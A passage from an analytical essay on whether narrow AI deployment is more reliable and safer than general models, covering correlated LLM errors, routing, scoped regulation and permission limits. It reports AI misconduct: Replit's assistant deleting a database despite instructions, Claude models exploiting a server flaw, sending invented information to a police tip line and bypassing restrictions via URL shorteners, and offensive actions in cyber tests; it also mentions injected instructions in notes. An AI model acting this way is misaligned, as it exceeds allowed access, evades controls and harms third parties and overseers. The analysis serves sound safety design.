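The last row matters most to a hospital that plans to accept unanimous answers without a human check. About one unanimous answer in 15 would be wrong with the shared errors, compared with about one in 700 if the errors were independent.

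### How often current models make the same mistakes

In that second case, any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.57, which is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better and compared their errors. The table shows results on 400 pairs from RewardBench.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the vote |
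|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

On RewardBench, three leading models from three different companies provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges, and their vote was little more than one point more accurate than their average. On a second dataset, which covers safety, their vote was right 68% of the time, below their average accuracy of 71%. Adding small models, which were weaker judges, made the panel more diverse. The larger panel gave the best vote on the safety data, but on RewardBench the three leading models did better alone.

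Some of the measured correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. If a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly will be marked wrong on that item. For judges that are right 92% of the time, a few wrong labels could account for a large share of the errors. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting labels barely changed the result, but the check they report was on the small open models, which make many more errors of their own.

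Other studies also find that language models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate overall. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no way of weighting the votes fixed this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. That figure may overstate how much faulty reasoning the models share, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

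In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These shared errors help explain why the vote lost, but so does its equal weighting of the weakest and best models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the collective "knows" the answer.

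Developers can reduce the overlap by choosing members carefully. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. On ten unrelated benchmarks, the rate of shared wrong answers above chance was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Similarity of meaning alone did not predict shared errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) recommends giving models from the same family a single shared vote. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found the errors in its mixed committees independent enough for voting to help in practice, so developers have to measure the correlation for each task.

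A very different kind of system may be more useful for flagging possible errors than for voting on answers. Suppose a hospital runs two coding systems, each wrong on 10% of phrases, and sends every disagreement to a human. If their errors have a correlation of 0.57, both systems are wrong on 6.2% of phrases, and the check can miss all of those. With a correlation of 0.07, the value Hossain and colleagues measured between leading and small open judges, both are wrong on only 1.6%, although staff would have to review 17% of phrases instead of 8%. A dictionary such as KIRI and a large language model work so differently that their error correlation might be close to that low, but nobody seems to have measured it.

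### Sending each query to a separate specialist

The remaining option is to keep the specialists as separate models and add a router that sends each query to one of them. Pan's small reward models would need a router, because their 10.8-point lead over the all-in-one model depends on every question reaching the right specialist.

Suppose that a specialist's accuracy is a on its own kind of query and b on others, and that a general model's accuracy is g. If the router is right with probability r, separate specialists do better when

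r × a + (1 − r) × b > g

or r > (g − b)/(a − b). For Pan's models, a is 86.4% and g is 75.6%. If a specialist that receives the wrong kind of question does no better than a coin toss, b is 50%, and the router has to be right just over 70% of the time. That should be easy. But if the specialists lead by only one point, say 91% against 90%, the router has to be right nearly 98% of the time.

Sending a query to the wrong model can greatly reduce accuracy. In Pei and colleagues' tests, the coding version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.4% on coding and the science version 8.5%, so each 1% of coding questions sent to the science version would lower the coding score by about 0.6 points. Inside a mixture of experts, a poor choice of expert affects one token at one layer, and later layers may make up for it. A router between separate models chooses once for the whole query, usually before any of the models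 has processed it.

Sending a query to the wrong specialist is a failure that a single general model doesn't have, and it can be hard to notice. The wrong specialist will often answer anyway, in the expected format and perhaps with high confidence, as CLIP did on new classes after some kinds of tuning. Some queries also don't fit exactly one specialist. A question about an antidepressant for a patient with kidney failure belongs to both psychiatry and nephrology, and a question about a billing dispute may belong to neither these nor any other specialist. The router has to recognise all these cases, so it needs some breadth itself, even if its task is simpler than answering.

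An operator can limit the damage from routing mistakes by sending low-confidence queries to a general model or a person, if the router's confidence is well calibrated. Routing decisions are also easy to log and check against a labelled sample. But testing each specialist only on its own field can't reveal routing mistakes, so the operator has to test the whole system on unsorted queries, including some that no specialist should answer.

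## Whether narrower deployment is safer

Premise 4 is that narrower deployment avoids the loss of reliability without adding a greater risk. Many people who favour narrow AI on safety grounds would accept that a general model may make fewer errors. They argue that people can test a system with a bounded scope, that restricting its abilities and permissions limits the harm it can do, and that these benefits persist in real use.

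Since a model and its deployment can each be narrow or broad, there are four combinations.

| | Narrow deployment | Broad deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | A dictionary that proposes codes for one hospital's notes | A face-recognition network connected to every camera in a city |
| General model | A language model that can only propose codes for one hospital's notes | An agent with a browser, an email account and a company credit card |

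A restricted general model keeps its other abilities, which matters when it receives unexpected input. If a discharge note contains a sentence telling the reader to email the patient's file to a stranger, a dictionary such as KIRI looks up the phrases as usual. A general model might try to send the email and fail only because it has no email tool. A fine-tuned model falls in between, since it keeps much of what its base model could do. However, an operator can restrict a general model in an afternoon without any training data, and can loosen the restrictions just as quickly.

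### Approval for a stated scope

When engineers in safety-critical fields call a machine safe, they usually specify for what use. Developers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Tests on dry city streets provide little evidence of how a car will drive in snow, so a car tested only on those streets should keep to them. In highly automated cars, the software must also bring the car to a safe stop if it can't continue within its domain.

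Regulators approve medical devices for an intended use in much the same way. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. The authorisation covered people aged 22 or over who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the disease, photographed with one model of camera. It excluded pregnant patients and people who had had laser treatment, among others. In a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the device correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. A clinic with similar patients can expect roughly those rates if it uses the same camera, but not if it uses a different one, as D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with the same disease showed.

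When a system has a stated scope, testers know which inputs to sample, and some industries also set a target failure rate. SIL 4 is the strictest level in the main standard for industrial safety equipment. Rabanser and colleagues give its limit as a dangerous failure probability of 1 in 100,000, but the standard's actual limit is 1 in 10,000 for equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown system. Since n tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/n, demonstrating even the looser limit would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. That is feasible for software that reads one kind of note, if someone can check the answers.

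Testing can't show that an aircraft meets aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, so engineers calculate its failure rate from those of its parts. Suppose an aircraft has two sensors that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. This calculation requires a list of the ways each part can fail, and Rabanser and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator models thousands of failure modes for reactors. Nobody can write a complete list for a neural network, however narrow its task. KataGo was built only to play Go, and its developers still didn't foresee how amateurs could beat it. A narrower scope makes a learned system easier to test, but it doesn't allow the analysis that makes very low failure rates credible.

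Rabanser and colleagues argue that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its envelope. But the deployment mostly determines that envelope, so a hospital can test a general model on its notes as easily as it can test a dictionary. The general model's result is less durable, because the provider may replace the model and the hospital would then have to repeat the test. A general model also accepts any text, including instructions hidden in a note, which a random sample of ordinary notes wouldn't test for.

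Scopes are also harder to state for language than for roads. "Discharge notes from this hospital" describes where the inputs come from but not what they contain. That description can stay accurate even when the notes change because the hospital opens a new ward or adopts a new template.

### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models. Breadth helps determine which models count as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model may qualify if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that a specialised model above that threshold, such as one for transcription or weather forecasting, is excluded if it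 lacks broader abilities. The law firm Freshfields notes that a model below the threshold can still count if it is general and competent enough. Providers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk have extra duties, such as notifying the Commission and taking steps to keep the model safe and secure.

The EU AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. A system is high-risk if it is meant for a listed sensitive use, such as triaging emergency patients. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs a third-party assessment, or a safety component of one. A small model built only for emergency triage is therefore high-risk, while a chatbot that suggests recipes isn't. The classification doesn't rest on an assumption that narrow systems are safe or more reliable than general ones.

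Because a general-purpose system has no single purpose, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) classify it by how its provider presents it. If the provider describes the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them and the whole system counts as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's marketing promotes such uses. Even if adopted, the guidelines wouldn't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

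The provider's obligations can also pass to a user who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, according to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm. Suppose a company sells an assistant for office work and credibly excludes medical uses. A hospital that set it up to rank emergency patients would have changed the assistant's purpose, and would probably have to meet those obligations itself.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU regulation amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

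The European Union's amendment also ties the definition of a safety component to whether the provider intends the system to prevent or reduce certain risks. This makes the rules clearer, but two identical systems could face different duties if their providers describe them differently. The draft guidelines limit this problem by requiring providers to describe a system consistently across all their materials.

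The law can require a company to state the scope of its system and hold the company responsible for it, but whether the system stays within that scope depends on its abilities and permissions.

### Permissions and harm

Rabanser and colleagues' safety score is based on a standard formula for risk:

expected harm = probability of breaking a rule × average severity when it happens

Better training mainly lowers the probability that an agent breaks a rule, while restricting its permissions can also lower the severity of a breach. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of tasks. If it can delete patient records and the typical breach has the maximum severity of 1, the expected harm is 0.02 per task. If it can only propose changes and the typical breach has a severity of 0.25, the expected harm is 0.005. Training alone would have to cut the breach rate to 0.5% to get the same reduction.

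However, telling a model not to do something doesn't remove its ability to do it. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. An account with read-only access would have prevented the deletion even if the model ignored its instructions. They also mention a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. The chatbot had a fairly narrow job and could do harm without special permissions, just by giving bad advice.

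Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives more detailed evidence about access. It describes four kinds of action that the company's Claude models took on real websites and servers:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form that they shouldn't have submitted
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
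- using URL-shortening services to get around the limits of their own web-fetching tool

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the server belonged to a university and that the form, to which Claude sent invented information, was a police department's tip line. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour.

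That response shows why permissions matter apart from breadth of training. A model without internet access can't send a false tip to the police, even if its training and abilities are unchanged. In earlier, more serious incidents, Claude attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic later reworked one of the transcripts so that it contained stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 then acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. In these tests, a working barrier would have been more dependable than the model's judgement. Anthropic considers offensive actions like these unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

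But the October report shows the limits of restricting a general model. Two of the four kinds of action were ways around a restriction, and one of those restrictions was part of Claude's own tool. A model that knows about URL shorteners can find a gap that the tool's designer overlooked, while a specialist trained only to assign codes to discharge notes couldn't. As general models become more capable, their operators will need restrictions that hold even if the model looks for a way around them, such as a network with no outside connection. The report isn't a controlled comparison, though, because it covers no narrow models with the same access. It also doesn't give the number of runs reviewed, so readers can't calculate how often these actions occur.

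Narrow software with broad permissions can also do great damage. In 2012, faulty automated trading software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The software used no machine learning and could only trade. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to consequential decisions.

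They also warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance per year of a severe fault in its coding software. On average, one hospital a year is affected, whatever software they use. If they all use unrelated systems, the chance that ten or more have a fault in the same year is less than one in ten million. If they all use one model and any fault comes from that model, there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 have it at once. This is a good reason not to rely on a single general model everywhere. Separate specialist models would help only if they were really different, because those fine-tuned from the same base model could share its faults.

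### Inputs from outside the scope

Real users don't keep to a specification, so a specialist will meet cases it wasn't built for. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a specialist gets 1% of in-scope cases wrong and 80% of out-of-scope cases. A general model gets 2% and 10% wrong. If q is the share of cases that are out of scope, the total error rates are

specialist: 0.01(1 − q) + 0.80q

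general model: 0.02(1 − q) + 0.10q

If every case is in scope, the specialist makes half as many errors as the general model. If 5% of cases are out of scope, the specialist gets 4.95% of all cases wrong and the general model gets 2.4% wrong. Their error rates are equal when about 1.4% of cases are out of scope.

An operator would find it hard to tell whether a hospital is above or below that threshold. If staff checked 1,000 random cases and found ten out of scope, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The share can also change after the check.

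The specialist does much better if it passes unfamiliar cases to a person. The table assumes that 500 of 10,000 cases are out of scope and that people make no errors on the cases they receive.

| Arrangement | In-scope errors | Out-of-scope errors | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 95 | 400 | 4.95% |
| General model alone | 190 | 50 | 2.40% |
| Specialist, with nine in ten of its out-of-scope errors handed to a person | 95 | 40 | 1.35% |
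| General model, with nine in ten of its out-of-scope errors handed to a person | 190 | 5 | 1.95% |
| Specialist, with nine in ten out-of-scope cases sent to the general model | 95 | 85 | 1.80% |

A specialist model that hands unfamiliar inputs to people performs best, even against a general model with the same help, because most of the general model's errors are on ordinary inputs, which a check for unfamiliar ones doesn't catch. Combining the two models requires no staff and still performs better than either model alone, but it brings back the routing errors that come with any system of separate models.

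The specialist needs to catch only about 64% of its out-of-scope errors, not 90%, to match the general model alone. But even that may be impractical if there are too many false alarms. Li and Wicker's Bayesian router detected unfamiliar questions with an AUROC of only 0.75. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC that caught 90% of out-of-scope cases would also flag about 63% of in-scope ones. Staff would have to review about 6,000 of the 9,500 ordinary cases. Catching only 64% would still mean reviewing about 2,600. To catch 90% while flagging just 5% of ordinary cases, the detector would need an AUROC of about 0.98.

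Some limits on a model's scope are easy to check. Conventional software can tell from a patient's record that the patient is 15 or that a photograph came from the wrong camera, before the case reaches the specialist model. Cases that look normal, such as a rare disease described in ordinary words, are harder to catch, and the experiments with CLIP suggest that a tuned model may be overconfident on them.

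A narrow tool that hands over a case can also do harm if nobody competent is available to take it. In Wu and colleagues' medical tests, doing nothing scored worse than following any of the clinical tools. If a narrow tool often declines, its users may also turn to an unrestricted chatbot, which has none of the hospital's safeguards. So before choosing a narrow tool, an organisation should work out who will handle the cases it declines and whether they have the time.

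### The case for narrow tools and the case for general models

Eric Drexler gave one of the most detailed arguments for bounded systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could become very capable as a collection of services, each with a defined task and limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could expand to any task without anyone building a single agent that pursues long-term goals of its own. People could test each service, restrict the information it receives, and use some services to check others. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler applied the idea to large language models, with separate roles for proposing plans, judging them and carrying them out.

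This is mainly an argument for narrow deployment, since one general model could fill several of the roles. But if it does, it may make the same mistakes when judging a plan as when proposing it. Even models from different companies often made the same mistakes in Hossain and colleagues' tests.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that governments should prevent companies from building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which he considers the most dangerous kind. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Under his proposal, systems that lack at least one of the three properties could remain available as "Tool AI". For example, a program that predicts how proteins fold can far surpass people at that task without being able to plan a cyberattack. In his view, a highly intelligent and autonomous general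 model would be dangerous even if it performed every narrow task perfectly, because people might lose control of it. Evidence that general models are more accurate than specialised ones therefore doesn't refute his argument.

The main difficulty is keeping tools from becoming agents. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that can act and gather its own information will usually be more useful than one that waits for a person, so competition favours agents. Developers have since turned language models into agents, largely by giving them software tools and letting them run in a loop. The same pressure can lead people to lift restrictions on permissions when they become inconvenient, which is one reason Aguirre wants legal limits as well as voluntary ones. But many jobs don't need much autonomy, and a hospital, for example, loses little if its coding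 software can't browse the web.

Peter Belcak, Greg Heinrich and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA make a more practical case in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They argue that most of the calls an agent makes to its language model are repetitive and narrow, such as filling in a form in a fixed format. A small fine-tuned model can handle these more cheaply, and a developer can retrain it quickly when it goes wrong. They estimated that small models could replace 40% to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents. NVIDIA has a commercial interest here, since it publishes small models and sells the hardware for running and tuning them. (It also sells the chips for large models, so its interests don't all point the same way.)

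The researchers make a stronger case on cost than on reliability, because they based their estimates on their own judgement rather than on running the agents with the replacements. Pan's reward models suggest that small specialists can be more accurate than a small general model, but fine-tuning can also make a model worse, as it did with the robot failure detectors. If a job takes ten steps and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 90% of the time. A check that corrects half of the errors at each step would raise that to about 95%. Dividing a job into small steps makes such checks easier to add, which may matter more for reliability than model size.

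Using narrow components doesn't necessarily make the whole system narrow. According to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, the EU's draft guidelines treat several components that together influence a high-risk decision as one system. That is sensible, because a person refused a loan is affected by the combined decision, however many models produced it.

Others expect general models to become more reliable than narrow ones. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a field. This doesn't directly favor general models, because a general method can produce a narrow system such as KataGo, but the argument for general models is similar. Severe errors often involve unusual cases, and a broadly trained model is more likely to have learned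 something relevant to them. The best evidence for this in earlier comparisons is CLIP's performance on sketches and TimesFM-3's smaller worst-case error on short forecasts. The developer of a model with millions of users also has many chances to find and fix faults.

In the invented example, the general model's error rate on ordinary cases would only have to fall from 2% to below about 1.37% for the model to overtake the specialist, assuming the same handover to people and no improvement on unusual cases. The specialist might improve too, but large companies are spending far more on general models than a hospital can spend on its own.

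Greater accuracy would justify using a general model for the job, but not giving it wider permissions, since even a model that codes notes better than any specialist doesn't need an email account. The improvements that make a model more accurate may also make it better at finding gaps in its restrictions, as Claude did with URL shorteners. Operators could get most of the benefit of both approaches by giving a general model a bounded job and enforcing the bounds outside the model. The remaining disagreement with Aguirre is whether those bounds would hold against much more capable systems, and tests of today's models can't settle that.
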